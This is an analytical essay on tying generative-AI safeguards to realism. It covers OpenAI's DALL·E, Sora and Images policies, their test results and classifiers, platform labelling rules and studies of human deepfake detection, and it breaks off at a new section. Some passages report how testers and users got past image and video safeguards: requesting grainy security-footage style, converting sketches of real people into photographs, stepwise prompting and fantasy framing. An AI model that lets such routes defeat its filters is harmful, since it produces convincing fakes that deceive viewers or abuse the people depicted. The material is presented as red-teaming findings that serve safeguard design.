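# Should safeguards on generative AI tighten as its output becomes more realistic?

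## What would it mean to tie safeguards to realism?

Generative AI models turn a written request, a picture or a voice sample into new images, video, speech or text. People can mistake much of this output for the real thing, and they use it for films, advertising, jokes, fraud and harassment. Developers, platforms and legislators respond with safeguards, which are measures that limit or mark what a model produces. Some safeguards depend on realism, which is how closely an output resembles a genuine recording, document or person. These safeguards are stricter for output that could pass as genuine than for stylised output, which is plainly drawn, animated or otherwise not a recording.

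Suppose one user asks an image generator for a news photograph of a named senator in handcuffs, flanked by police, and another asks for a newspaper cartoon of the same scene. A system with a realism rule refuses the photograph and draws the cartoon, because people treat photographs as evidence. Someone who scrolls past the photograph may believe that police arrested the senator, while someone who sees the cartoon learns only that its maker thinks the senator is a crook.

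Both realistic and cartoonish AI images are in circulation. Tuquero (2025), in *The AI president*, found an AI image of Senator Adam Schiff in handcuffs and a cartoon of Trump firing the chair of the Federal Reserve on Donald Trump's Truth Social account. In January 2026 the White House, which had been posting AI cartoons for months, posted a realistic altered photograph of the civil rights attorney Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears after her arrest. Huamani (2026), in *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’*, quotes the information scientist David Rand, who thought the purpose of the altered photograph was "much more ambiguous" than that of the cartoons. On December 1, *FAKE Image Shows Andrew and Tristan Tate Leaving U.S. District Court* (Lead Stories, 2026) debunked another picture of public figures in handcuffs.

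### Four things "realistic" can mean

The image of the senator looks like a photograph, resembles a real person, shows something that could happen, and may fool people. These properties often occur together, which is why we use the word "realistic" for all of them, but an image can easily have some without the others.

A photorealistic image or video looks as if a camera had recorded it. Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, notes that realism has no widely accepted formal definition, and proposes that an image is realistic if it appears to have come about in a particular way. Realism is then relative to a reference set. A scan of a handwritten digit can be realistic as a handwritten digit even though it is a bad example of a natural photograph, and a cartoon can be realistic as a cartoon. Whoever writes a safeguard therefore has to specify what an output must resemble to count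 as realistic, and for images the usual answer is a camera recording.

Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, measure the photorealism of a set of AI images by how badly people do at telling them from real photographs. This makes photorealism a matter of degree.

Likeness is resemblance to a particular identifiable person, and a drawing can achieve it. DiFabio (2013), in *Thomas Nast takes down Tammany*, recounts how William "Boss" Tweed, the corrupt New York politician, escaped from custody in 1875 and made his way to Spain, where an officer recognised him from a Thomas Nast cartoon. Caricaturing a face may even make it easier to recognise, as it did in several experiments cited in *fMRI evidence that hyper-caricatured faces activate object-selective cortex*. But *The effect of caricaturing on the esthetic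 appeal of familiar faces* points out that people recognise simple line drawings poorly, taking around four seconds even when the drawing is a caricature.

Plausibility is how believable the depicted scene is. In March 2023 Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, used the image generator Midjourney to illustrate an imaginary arrest of Donald Trump. According to Lead Stories (2023), the pictures with police officers could seem believable at first, but the series went on to show Trump exercising in a prison gym and escaping through a tunnel to a McDonald's. The story became impossible to believe even though Trump's face stayed the same.

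Capacity to deceive is how likely an output is to give people false beliefs in the setting where they see it. Fortune (2023) reported that Higgins had said in the thread that the images were AI-generated, though by his account Midjourney locked him out anyway. The Quint then found the same images in posts announcing that Trump had been arrested in Washington. Only the accompanying text had changed. Deception also doesn't require photorealism. According to one account of the *Harper's Weekly* cover that led to Tweed's identification, the Spanish authorities could not read its English text. Because the cartoon showed Tweed collaring two small thieves, they concluded that he was wanted for kidnapping children.

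Each property can also occur alone:

| Output | Photorealism | Likeness | Plausible scene | Capacity to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographic-looking image of an invented woman on a winged horse | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cartoon of a real senator as an octopus | No | Yes | No | No |
| Pencil sketch of an invented man waiting for a bus | No | No | Yes | No |
| Bar chart of false vote totals, posted as the official count | No | No | No scene at all | Yes |

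Measuring photorealism does not fully separate how an image looks from whether its scene is plausible. The clues that Kamali and colleagues list include objects that could not work and behaviour that would be odd in the culture shown, so an image with a camera-like surface can still score low on their measure of photorealism if its scene is implausible.

### Safeguards, and the rules that trigger them

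A realism rule still needs something to trigger. The main options are:

- refusal, where the system declines a request before generating anything;
- filters, which block an uploaded image or a finished output;
- access limits, such as age checks, restrictions on uploading faces, or suspended accounts;
- labels that viewers can see;
- provenance marking, which records in metadata or a watermark that AI made or altered the file;
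- legal penalties for making or sharing certain output.

Developers combine several kinds of safeguards. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes refusals, filters on both input and output, metadata in the industry format C2PA, and SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. Refusals and filters block an image, whereas labels and provenance marking allow it but are meant to change what people believe about it.

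One option is a realism threshold, which applies a stricter safeguard once an output is judged realistic enough. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), on an early video generator, describes a policy of this kind that rejected realistic images of children but allowed non-sexual cartoon ones. A sliding scale would instead increase strictness by degrees. A sketch might carry only a hidden watermark, a painterly portrait might also carry a visible label, and a photographic image of a named person might require that person's consent. Thresholds are easier to explain and enforce, but they can treat two nearly identical images differently, and a user can get around them by requesting a slightly painterly image and making it more realistic with another tool. A scale avoids the abrupt change in treatment but requires a trustworthy measure of realism along its whole length, which, according to Theis,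 nobody has.

Rules can also apply to either individual outputs or whole models. A rule about individual outputs would apply to the senator's photograph but still let the same model draw the cartoon. A rule about a whole model would depend on how realistic its output can get, and might impose identity checks on every user, including cartoonists. OpenAI assesses both, though for different risks. Its monitors check individual images against policy, and under its Preparedness Framework it tests entire models against "High" capability thresholds in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Photorealism is not one of the framework's categories, but the company lists the new model's "heightened realism" as a safety challenge because it could make deepfakes more convincing. So "tighten as output becomes more realistic" can mean treating photographs more strictly than cartoons today, or treating next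 year's generator more strictly than this year's, and an argument for one does not necessarily support the other.

Rules about single outputs have a timing problem because a developer checks an image when the model makes it, before anyone has written the caption or chosen the audience. OpenAI's Sora card gives the example of a protest scene that is harmless as fiction but disinformation when someone presents it as current news. A participant in *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) described how she and a boyfriend had used an app to make intimate videos of themselves for fun. After they separated and she married, he sent the videos to her husband.

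### A simple model of the harm

To see where realism matters, it helps to split the harm from an output into a part that depends on belief and a part that does not:

expected harm = (probability of being believed × harm if believed) + harm done even when everyone knows it is fake

The example below compares three cases: a fraud video of a company's director ordering an urgent payment, a satirical clip of a president dancing on a pile of money, and a sexual image of a real person who never agreed to it. The numbers are invented, in arbitrary units of harm, and only illustrate how the parts interact.

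| Case | Harm if believed | Harm when known to be fake | Chance of belief, photorealistic / stylised | Expected harm, photorealistic / stylised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud video | 100 | 0 | 30% / 1% | 30 / 1 |
| Satirical clip | 20 | 1 | 5% / 1% | 2 / 1.2 |
| Sexual image | 40 | 60 | 50% / 2% | 80 / 60.8 |

A photorealistic fraud video does 0.30 × 100 + 0 = 30 units of harm, while one with a cartoon director does 0.01 × 100 + 0 = 1. Pushing fraudsters from photorealism to cartoons therefore removes almost all the harm. The same change removes less than a quarter of the harm from the sexual image, because 60 of its 80 units don't depend on anyone being fooled. Satire does little harm even when it is photorealistic, so a strict rule mostly stops people from making jokes.

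In this model, realism affects harm only by changing the probability that people believe the output is real. Labels and watermarks also work only by changing that probability, so they could do a great deal about fraud but very little about the 60 units in the sexual case.

It is debatable how much harm a fake does when nobody believes it, and whose harm counts. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (2024) locates some sexual harms in the making of an image as well as in its distribution, because the maker exploits a person's sexual identity for someone else's gratification. In *Deepfakes at Face Value*, Kirkpatrick (2026) argues that a pornographic deepfake wrongs its subject even if nobody else could ever see it, because it takes away the subject's authority over what others do with their image. On this view, a disclaimer does not make the deepfake acceptable, just as admitting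 to a forged signature does not make the forgery acceptable. Kirkpatrick concedes that some readers will not share the intuition about purely private images. Such an image would also, strictly speaking, wrong its subject without harming them, so only someone who counts wrongs as well as harms would include it when weighing safeguards. Nor does Kirkpatrick's distinction depend on photorealism. Kirkpatrick considers a realistic oil painting of a celebrity permissible because the painter interprets the subject, but not the use of an algorithm that processes the subject's face to simulate them.

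Other harms start when people believe the content and continue after they stop believing it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that damage to reputation and relationships may persist after the content is proven fake, because people often keep their first emotional response. The model can account for this by including the harm that a correction doesn't undo in "harm if believed".

Its most questionable assumption is that realism does not affect the harm done by a known fake. A photorealistic sexual image might well humiliate its subject more than a crude drawing would, even when viewers know both are fake. If so, the figure of 60 units should be lower for the stylised version, and a realism rule would do more good than the table suggests.

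The model also implies a ceiling on harm, because extra realism adds harm only while it makes the output more believable. Suppose better rendering raises the fraud video's chance of success from 5% to 30%, and the remaining 70% of targets are safe because they phone the director back or because the company requires a second signature. Sharper skin texture would then leave expected harm at 30. That is a reason to stop tightening safeguards with each further gain in realism, but not to relax them, since harm is then at its highest. Whether belief has levelled off depends on the medium and the test. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) cites studies in which people did only slightly better than guessing, while adults tested by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, were right 85%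 of the time.

### How researchers measure detection

In the usual experiment people look at a mixture of real and synthetic items and say which is which. When half are synthetic, guessing scores 50%, which is the chance level. A percentage correct hides a good deal, though, so researchers count two things separately. A hit is a synthetic item that the participant calls synthetic. A false alarm is a real item that the participant calls synthetic. From these they compute sensitivity:

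d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is about 0.25 and z(40%) is about −0.25. Someone with 60% hits and 40% false alarms therefore has a d′ of 0.25 − (−0.25), or about 0.5, which is weak. Someone who guesses has equal rates of hits and false alarms, so their d′ is zero however often they answer "synthetic".

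The share of synthetic images a detector catches can be badly misleading on its own. Kim and colleagues gave AI models the portraits they had earlier shown to 1,667 adults. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 96.2% of the synthetic faces but also called 68.2% of the real photographs synthetic. The adults caught 84.7% of the synthetic faces and mislabeled only 14.3% of the real ones. They were better at telling the two apart, with a d′ (a measure of discrimination that uses both rates) of about 2.1, compared with 1.3 for the model.

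A perfect score must be corrected before calculating d′, because z(100%) is infinite. The standard correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of items. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) gives the formula for a test of whether people can spot AI teammates. Claude Fable 5 caught all 132 synthetic portraits and wrongly flagged 15 of 66 real ones, so its corrected rates are 132.5/133 and 15.5/67, which give a d′ of 3.41.

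Researchers report the ability to tell real images from synthetic ones, d′, separately from a general leaning towards one answer, often measured as the criterion, c. The distinction matters in teaching detection because training could make people answer "AI" more often without making them better at telling the two apart. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that analysts' d′ rose by 0.36 after a course, while the shift in criterion was small and not statistically significant, even though the course showed them 50 synthetic images and only 7 real ones.

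The miss rate on these tests gives a rough estimate of the probability of belief in the harm model. At 60% hits, 40% of the fakes pass as real. The estimate is rough partly because participants know that fakes are present and are looking for them, whereas Jeremy Carrasco, a media literacy specialist whom Huamani interviewed, thinks an ordinary viewer would notice even gibberish on a street sign only in the best case. People can also lower their miss rate just by distrusting everything, which leaves d′ unchanged and makes them reject genuine recordings. Politicians can exploit that distrust. DW's *Why does Donald Trump keep sharing AI fakes?* (2025) reports that Trump dismissed an authentic photograph of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris as AI-altered, an example of what researchers call the liar's dividend. The two-part sum counts only the harm done by fakes, so it leaves out the harm of disbelieving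 something true.

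## How do AI companies already restrict realistic output more than stylised output?

OpenAI has had special rules for realistic images of people since 2022. It also publishes system cards describing the risks and safeguards of its image and video models, so we can check what happened to those rules as the models' output became more realistic. YouTube, TikTok and Meta host content that people often made elsewhere, and they mostly use realism to decide which posts need a label.

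### OpenAI's rules from 2022 to 2026

OpenAI first restricted what testers could share. In May 2022, when a limited group had been using the image generator DALL·E 2 for about a month, Jang (2022) reported in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that OpenAI had asked them not to share photorealistic images that included faces. The request didn't cover making such images or sharing drawings of faces. Jang attributed it to the bias that the model had inherited from its training data, not to the risk that someone would mistake the faces for real ones.

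Later that year, OpenAI lifted its general limit on realistic faces and restricted the faces of real people instead. Vice's *DALL-E Is Now Generating Realistic Faces of Fake People* quotes the email in which OpenAI told testers that two new safeguards had made the change possible. The system now rejected attempts to create the likeness of any public figure, where it had previously blocked only political figures. It also blocked people from uploading a face to generate similar ones, a rule that OpenAI described in its own announcement as covering "realistic faces".

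In October 2023, DALL·E 3 restricted images of public figures regardless of style, so the restriction applied to satirical cartoons as well as realistic fakes. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), ChatGPT removed public figures' names when it rewrote users' requests for the image model. A request for a digital painting of LeBron James as a jockey became a request for a painting of "a professional basketball player". OpenAI tested the system on 500 artificial prompts for public figures, and none of the resulting images showed one. On 500 harder prompts from its early trial, the system refused 62.8% of the time and produced a public figure about 0.7% of the time.

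When OpenAI released its video generator Sora in December 2024, it again set different rules for realistic and cartoon children. If users uploaded pictures for Sora to animate, OpenAI rejected realistic children but allowed non-sexual cartoon ones. If a user only described a child in words, OpenAI didn't reject the request outright, but applied much stricter limits on sexual, violent and self-harm content.

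In March 2025 OpenAI built image generation into its GPT-4o model and relaxed the rule on public figures. As it explained in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), users could now make images of adult public figures, photorealistic ones included, unless the person had opted out. The company wanted to leave room for educational, historical, satirical and political uses. It kept several stricter rules for photorealistic output:

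- Users could not edit uploaded images of photorealistic children, though they could generate photorealistic children from scratch.
- The system tried to block photorealistic images of public figures who were minors.
- Violence was generally acceptable in fiction and art, but OpenAI aimed to prevent photorealistic, graphically violent images "in certain contexts".

Sora 2 arrived six months later with much tighter rules on real people. According to the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), OpenAI restricted uploads of images that showed a photorealistic person, banned generating public figures from text, and blocked generating any other real person who had not consented through a feature called cameo. These rules loosened too. By March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users could upload photographs of family and friends if they attested that everyone shown had agreed.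 OpenAI applied stricter limits to these videos than to cameos, and even stricter limits when the photograph showed a child or a young-looking person.

OpenAI also narrowed its commitment to visible watermarks. At launch, every Sora 2 video carried one (OpenAI, *Launching Sora responsibly*, 2025). By March 2026, the company promised a moving watermark on only "many" outputs, but on every shared video made from a photograph of a person. OpenAI closed Sora on April 26, about five weeks after describing the new upload rule, which left little time to learn whether attested consent worked in practice.

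### Did the rules tighten as realism rose?

OpenAI's restrictions did not tighten steadily as its output became more realistic. In 2023 it blocked images of public figures in every style, but in 2025, when its images were more photorealistic, it allowed images of adult public figures. Sora 2 launched with "sharper realism" than its predecessor and a near-total block on real people. OpenAI relaxed that block within six months, although the model's output had not become any less realistic.

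In both of its Sora 2 safety posts, OpenAI wrote that it had tightened its policies relative to image generation because of Sora's "greater realism and the addition of motion and audio". This is the clearest statement in OpenAI's documents that a more realistic system should face stricter rules, but realism is only one of the three reasons, and OpenAI does not separate its effect from that of motion and audio in the posts.

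OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) lists "heightened realism" as a new risk, and the September card for Images 2.5 gives almost the same warning. But the safeguards in the September card, such as a better-trained monitor that checks prompts and finished images, cover every image regardless of style. Neither card announces a new threshold for photorealistic output.

OpenAI has narrowed its bans in places, most obviously for adult public figures, but it enforces them more heavily. In 2022 Jang described text filters and an automated system for detecting violations. By September 2026 OpenAI was checking the request before generation, then the uploaded image, then the image and the request together, and finally the output. Better enforcement can make a narrower ban feasible. A company that can't tell a harmless picture of a president from a defamatory one has to ban both or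 allow both, and OpenAI banned both in DALL·E 3.

Most of OpenAI's photorealism rules apply to what the user uploads, not to what the model produces. A photograph of a person is good evidence that the person exists, so checking uploads for photorealism is a simple way to find the ones that show somebody's likeness. As a result, the rules can block stylised output while allowing realistic output. Under the 4o launch policy, a mother could not turn a photograph of her daughter into a storybook drawing, because that meant editing an image of a photorealistic child, but anyone could use a text prompt to generate a photorealistic picture of a child who didn't exist.

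That makes sense if the purpose is to protect real children from having their pictures altered, but it also makes these rules weak evidence that companies restrict output according to how realistic it looks. The limits on photorealistic gore and on photorealistic images of underage public figures are better evidence because they apply to the finished image. So is OpenAI's plan, in the DALL·E 3 card, to build monitoring that would flag photorealistic images for review as the models improved.

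### What the safety tests measured

OpenAI tested both of its 2026 image releases with prompts it designed to produce forbidden images. For Images 2.0 in its standard mode, 685 of 3,112 images broke the rules. The image monitor caught 598 of these and prompt checks caught another 60, so 27 got through, or 0.9% of all images.

Images 2.0 also has a "thinking" mode, which reasons about a request before drawing. In both this mode and the standard one, about 0.8% of all images were violating and undetected. The filters missed a larger share of the violating images in thinking mode, 12.5% compared with 3.9%, but there were fewer to catch. Thinking mode often turned a forbidden request into a harmless picture, so only 6.7% of its images broke the rules, compared with 22.0% in standard mode. A filter's miss rate can therefore be misleading unless we also know how much violating material reaches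 the filter.

OpenAI tested two models for Images 2.5, Sunburst and Flare, against Images 2.0 on the same prompts. An asterisk in the table marks a statistically significant difference from Images 2.0.

| Outcome | Images 2.0 | 2.5 Sunburst | 2.5 Flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model made a safe image | 75.2% | 77.0%* | 79.4%* |
| System blocked an unsafe image | 23.1% | 21.9%* | 19.2%* |
| Unsafe image reached the user | 1.64% | 1.09% | 1.41% |
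| Unsafe image reached the user, sexual prompts | 2.07% | 0.52% | 1.04% |
| Unsafe image reached the user, political prompts | 1.06% | 0.35% | 0.71% |
| Unsafe image reached the user, other prompts, including compromising images of real people | 2.08% | 1.64% | 1.53% |

The newer models responded to hostile prompts with safe images more often, so the system had less to block. Both differences are statistically significant overall. The share of unsafe images that reached the user fell from 1.64% to 1.09%, but this could be chance, since the difference is not significant overall or in any single category.

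In the sexual category, the percentages correspond to about 193 prompts. Four of these produced an unsafe image that reached the user with Images 2.0, and one did with Sunburst. That difference is too small to be statistically significant under the exact McNemar test OpenAI used, which uses only the prompts where two systems gave different results. Even if Sunburst had fixed three of the four failures and introduced no new ones, the p-value would be 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25, far above the usual cutoff of 0.05. In the extremism category, the fall from 2.56% to zero is a single image out of about 39.

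Images 2.0 has a failure rate of 1.64% in this comparison but 0.9% in its own card. The two evaluations evidently aren't interchangeable, so subtracting a number in one card from a number in the other wouldn't measure progress.

The tests also don't show whether the safeguards are stricter for realistic images, because OpenAI sorted the results by topic and not by style. A photorealistic fake of a politician and a cartoon of the same politician would both count as political. The comparison does suggest that a more realistic model didn't let noticeably more forbidden images through. But if a deepfake that slips past the filters now is more convincing than one that did so a year ago, each failure could do more damage, and the failure rate would have to fall to keep expected harm steady.

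The Sora 2 card reports separate results for sexual videos with and without someone's likeness. OpenAI's safeguards blocked 98.4% of unsafe videos that used a likeness and 96.0% of those that didn't. They also allowed slightly more of the acceptable requests in the likeness category, 97.6% compared with 96.2%. OpenAI used different prompts for the two categories, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that stronger protection for real people led to more legitimate requests being blocked.

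In OpenAI's 4o tests, stricter safeguards blocked more acceptable requests. OpenAI measured the effect of letting ChatGPT refuse requests itself, in addition to the filters. On prompts from human testers who were trying to break the system, the share of cases without a violating image rose from 95.5% to 97.1%, while the share of acceptable requests fulfilled fell from 94.1% to 85.6%. On prompts that reflected ordinary use, the first share rose only from 92.9% to 93.2%, and the second fell only from 99.6% to 99.3%. The extra refusals mainly affected people whose requests were acceptable but looked suspicious, and I expect many of them are satirists and horror artists.

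### How well can software tell a photograph from a drawing?

A rule that treats realistic and stylised images differently needs software that can tell them apart. OpenAI published an unusually detailed test of such software, a classifier for the original Sora. The classifier had to flag only realistic children, not children in an animated, cartoon or sketch style. OpenAI calls these drawn images "fictitious", a slightly confusing term because a photorealistic picture of an invented child is also fictitious.

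| Type of image | Images tested | Flagged as a realistic child | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic children | 1,589 | 1,555 | 97.86% |
| Realistic adults | 1,370 | 36 | 97.37% |
| Fictitious adults | 965 | 7 | 99.27% |
| Fictitious children | 1,050 | 323 | 69.24% |

The accuracy figures for adults in this table differ from those in OpenAI's card because OpenAI appears to have swapped the two. The card gives 99.28% for realistic adults and 97.37% for fictitious ones, but by its own counts, the classifier was right about 1,334 of 1,370 realistic adults (97.37%) and 958 of 965 fictitious adults (99.27%). The apparent swap doesn't affect the card's overall results.

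The classifier missed only 34 realistic children, but it flagged nearly a third of the drawn ones. Of its 366 wrong flags, 323 (88%) were drawn children. It rarely flagged drawn adults. So it could usually recognise that a picture showed a child, but it often mistook drawn children for realistic ones.

We can calculate the classifier's sensitivity, or d′, from the hits and false alarms in the table. It is about 4.0 for telling realistic children from realistic adults and about 2.5 for telling realistic children from drawn children. The classifier was therefore worse at the second distinction, which is the one that makes this a realism rule, at least on these images. OpenAI doesn't describe how photographic the drawn children looked, and polished 3D animation would be much harder to tell from realistic images than stick figures would.

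These errors may well be acceptable for child protection, because missing a photograph of a real child could lead to serious abuse, while wrongly blocking a cartoon stops someone from making an animation. OpenAI describes its approach as cautious, and a classifier that flags doubtful cases fits that description. But the same error rate may be hard to defend in a rule that protects, say, adult politicians from embarrassment.

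The share of flags that are correct also depends on the mix of images, which would be different outside the test. About a third of the test images showed realistic children, and 81% of the flags were correct. In an invented example, people upload 10,000 pictures, of which 100 show realistic children, 500 show drawn children and 9,400 are photographs of adults. With the same error rates, the classifier would flag about 98 pictures of realistic children, 154 of drawn children and 247 of adults, so only one flag in five would be correct.

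OpenAI built a new classifier for 4o image generation from the Sora one. It labels each uploaded image as showing a photorealistic adult, a photorealistic child or no photorealistic person. For both the adult and child classes, OpenAI reports recall (the share of such images that the classifier finds) and precision (the share of its positive answers that are correct).

| What the classifier looks for | Images of this kind | Precision | Recall |
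|---|---|---|---|
| Any photorealistic person | 2,033 | 90.5% | 99% |
| Photorealistic adult | 919 | 80% | 77.6% |
| Photorealistic child | 1,113 | 80% | 97% |

The classifier found about 2,013 of the 2,033 photorealistic people. If 90.5% of its positive answers were correct, it must also have wrongly labelled about 210 other images as photorealistic people. The test had close to 4,000 images, so this is roughly one in ten of those without a photorealistic person. The classifier still had trouble telling photographs from drawings, though perhaps less than in the Sora test. The tasks were different enough that a direct comparison is risky.

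Roughly seven in ten of the classifier's wrong "child" labels now came from mistaking adults for children. It failed to recognise about 206 adults as adults. It overlooked only about 20 photorealistic people altogether, so it must have labelled at least 185 of those adults as children, or about one adult in five overall. OpenAI says it tuned the classifier to call borderline cases children and warns that young-looking adults may be affected. Under the launch policy, an adult labelled as a child could not have edited a photograph of themselves.

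### Mixed styles and conversions between them

All of these tests class an image as either realistic or not, but many images fall in between, such as a photographed actor in a cartoon world, a painted-over photograph, or a computer-animated character with natural skin. Lowering a classifier's threshold to catch more realistic images will also catch more cartoons.

The features that make an image look like a good photograph don't always make it believable. When OpenAI's outside testers tried to get misleading photorealistic images out of DALL·E 3, the system often refused or produced something unconvincing. They got around this by asking for a particular style. The DALL·E 3 system card shows two pictures of a man in handcuffs leaving a burning building, one made by requesting a "photorealistic image" and the other by requesting grainy black-and-white security camera footage. The grainy version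 has less detail and colour but is more believable, because people expect security footage to look bad. A filter that looked for sharp, detailed images would therefore be stricter on the less believable picture.

OpenAI seems to have learned from this. It describes classifiers for Sora that flag "style or filter techniques" that could make election videos misleading. In a test on about 500 artificial prompts, its filter for deceptive election content caught 98.2% of the cases it was meant to catch, and 88.8% of its flags were correct. The filter may have done well partly because its subject is narrow. A filter for election deception can assess the candidate, the scene and the style together, without having to determine whether grainy footage is "realistic" in general.

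Converting stylised images into realistic ones is a bigger problem for rules that apply to uploads. A pencil sketch of a real classmate passes a check for photorealistic people, although it carries his likeness. The user can then ask the model to render the sketch as a photograph. Generating images from sketches is an advertised feature of ChatGPT Images 2.5. Checking only the upload misses the conversion, and checking only the finished image can't establish whether the boy in it is real. OpenAI's later systems therefore analyse the uploaded image together with the request, then check the output.

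Users can also reach a forbidden result in several small steps. Sora's testers picked the most worrying video from a series of attempts and used it as the starting point for the next one, eventually producing material that no single prompt would have. They also found that fantasy and science-fiction settings weakened the safeguards against sexual content until OpenAI added new ones. If fictional framing makes a system more permissive, people who want realistic output have a reason to start with fiction and gradually make it more realistic. A system with a realism threshold therefore needs to check the image again after every edit and consider where it came from.

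### How platforms use realism to decide on labels

YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* requires creators to disclose content that appears realistic and that AI generated or meaningfully altered. Its examples include extra footage of a real place, a tornado approaching a real city, and a real person who seems to be under arrest. A creator would have to disclose the fake photograph of a senator in handcuffs if it appeared in a video, but not the cartoon of the same scene.

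Realism also affects where YouTube puts its AI labels. Labels for photorealistic content may appear in the video player, where viewers are likely to see them. Labels for animated or other non-photorealistic AI content may appear in the expanded description, which many viewers never open. More realistic content can therefore get a more prominent label rather than a ban, and YouTube says that disclosure doesn't limit a video's audience or affect whether it can earn money.

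YouTube uses "realistic" to mean more than photorealistic. It lists someone riding a unicorn through a fantastical world as content that needs no disclosure, and sets no condition on how the video looks. The exemption evidently depends on the scene being impossible. But YouTube can also apply labels automatically, and the prominent label on the video player depends on photorealism. So a creator might have no duty to disclose a photorealistic unicorn and still find that label on the video.

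YouTube has a separate rule for music: creators must disclose AI-generated music when it is the main focus of a video, whether or not it sounds like a human performance. Dividing music into realistic and stylised might not have been much use, since it is hard to say what the musical equivalent of a cartoon would be.

Creators make the first judgement about whether a video needs a label, by answering a question during the upload. YouTube adds labels itself when a video comes from its own AI tools, carries C2PA metadata, or triggers its detection systems. An older version of YouTube's *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content* warned that YouTube might add labels that creators could not remove. Creators can now reverse most automatic labels, but not those based on YouTube's own tools, C2PA metadata or a manual review. This division seems sensible, because the classifiers in OpenAI's tests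 were unreliable on images that fell between photographs and drawings.

TikTok also ties labels to realism. Partnership on AI's *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content* lists where to draw the line for disclosure as one of the challenges the company faced. In TikTok's *Integrity and Authenticity* (2023), an early version of the rules, "realistic scenes" included fake people, places or events "that look like they are real", which comes close to restating the word. ConductAtlas' *AI-Generated Content Labeling Requirement* reproduces a clause from September 2026 that requires a label when AI or editing is used "to realistically depict people or scenes" but does not define "realistically".

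TikTok's 2023 rules also banned synthetic media with the likeness of a child or of an adult who wasn't a public figure, however realistic it was and even if it was labelled. Public figures could appear in some artistic and educational videos, but not in political or commercial endorsements. Labelling a video doesn't mean the person in it consented, so labels alone wouldn't protect private people. The 2026 clause more broadly forbids AI content that misleads people about matters of public importance or harms individuals.

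TikTok applies a broader rule to advertisers. In *Misleading and false content*, it asks them to add a label or disclaimer to content that AI has significantly modified, including fully AI-generated images, video and audio. The rule depends on how much of the advertisement AI made or changed, which is easier for an advertiser to judge than whether the result looks real, but it also covers obvious AI-generated cartoons.

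Unusually, Meta may require a label on photorealistic video or realistic-sounding audio that someone created or altered digitally, but not on images. This rule covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads. A user may therefore have to disclose a fake video of the senator's arrest but not a single frame from it posted as a picture, although Meta may label the picture automatically if it came from Meta's own AI tools. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, the company also began labelling files in May 2024 when it detected standard AI markers in them. Someone who removes the markers from a still image avoids both the disclosure requirement and this detection, even though a still image is enough to fake an arrest.

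Meta's rule for advertisements is more finely graded. An advertisement made with Meta's own AI tools gets no AI label unless the tools have significantly edited it or added a photorealistic human (Meta, 2025). After a significant edit, the label goes either behind a three-dot menu or beside the word "Sponsored". If the tools have added a photorealistic human, it always goes beside "Sponsored". The label on an advertisement with an AI-generated kitchen can therefore be hidden in the menu, but adding a photorealistic cook makes a visible label compulsory. Meta has in effect decided that viewers have a stronger interest in knowing about artificial people than about artificial settings.

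Google's public guidance for its Gemini assistant gives photorealism much less weight. In Google's *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps*, "photorealistic" is one of several styles that users can ask for, alongside charcoal, watercolour and cartoon, and Gemini may remove images that seem to break Google's general policies. Google has also had a narrower rule. When it introduced its Imagen 3 image model in 2024, TechYes reported that Gemini would not make photorealistic images of public figures. Gemini also refused content involving minors and gory, violent or sexual scenes, and TechYes did not describe those refusals as depending on style. The following March, OpenAI took the opposite approach to public figures and allowed adult ones in photorealistic images too.

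All the platform rules depend on identifying AI content, and that depends on a file's origin rather than its realism. Goldman (2024) reported in *TikTok will automatically label AI-generated posts using Adobe’s Content Credentials* that TikTok would begin labelling AI-generated posts automatically by reading their C2PA metadata. This metadata records how someone made a file, so it works equally well on a cartoon and a fake photograph. By March 2026 TikTok had labelled more than 1.3 billion videos through creators' disclosures, detection models and metadata (TikTok, 2026). It was also adding invisible watermarks, because metadata labels can disappear when people edit or re-upload a file.

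*TikTok adds new AI transparency and parental controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a tool that TikTok opened to the public in November 2026. Anyone can upload an image or video, even without an account, and the tool checks it for TikTok's watermark. This can identify content made with TikTok's own AI features. A realistic fake from another company's generator could produce no match, and a hurried user might take that as evidence that it was genuine.

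Meta's difficulties show that a labelling rule doesn't ensure AI content gets labelled. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's content decisions, expressed concern at reports that Meta applied C2PA standards inconsistently even to output from its own AI tools, and that only some of this output was properly labelled. For video, the standard label depended on users disclosing AI content or on someone escalating the case to Meta's policy team. The Board found these methods "neither robust nor comprehensive enough" for the amount of AI content and the speed at which it spreads. People who want to deceive others have no reason to disclose that they used AI, so a realism rule that relies on self-disclosure will mostly label honest creators' videos.

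## How well can people tell synthetic images and video from real ones?

In large experiments, people have correctly told synthetic images and video from real ones about half to three-quarters of the time. Their accuracy depends heavily on which fakes the researchers chose, and newer generators don't always produce fakes that are harder to spot.

Diel and colleagues pooled 56 papers in a 2024 meta-analysis. According to a summary by the company Ceartas, the 86,155 participants detected 53% of fake images and 57% of fake videos, and correctly judged 68% of real images to be real. These averages include both crude and excellent fakes, so they are a poor guide to how often people will detect any particular one.

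### Synthetic faces that look more real than real ones

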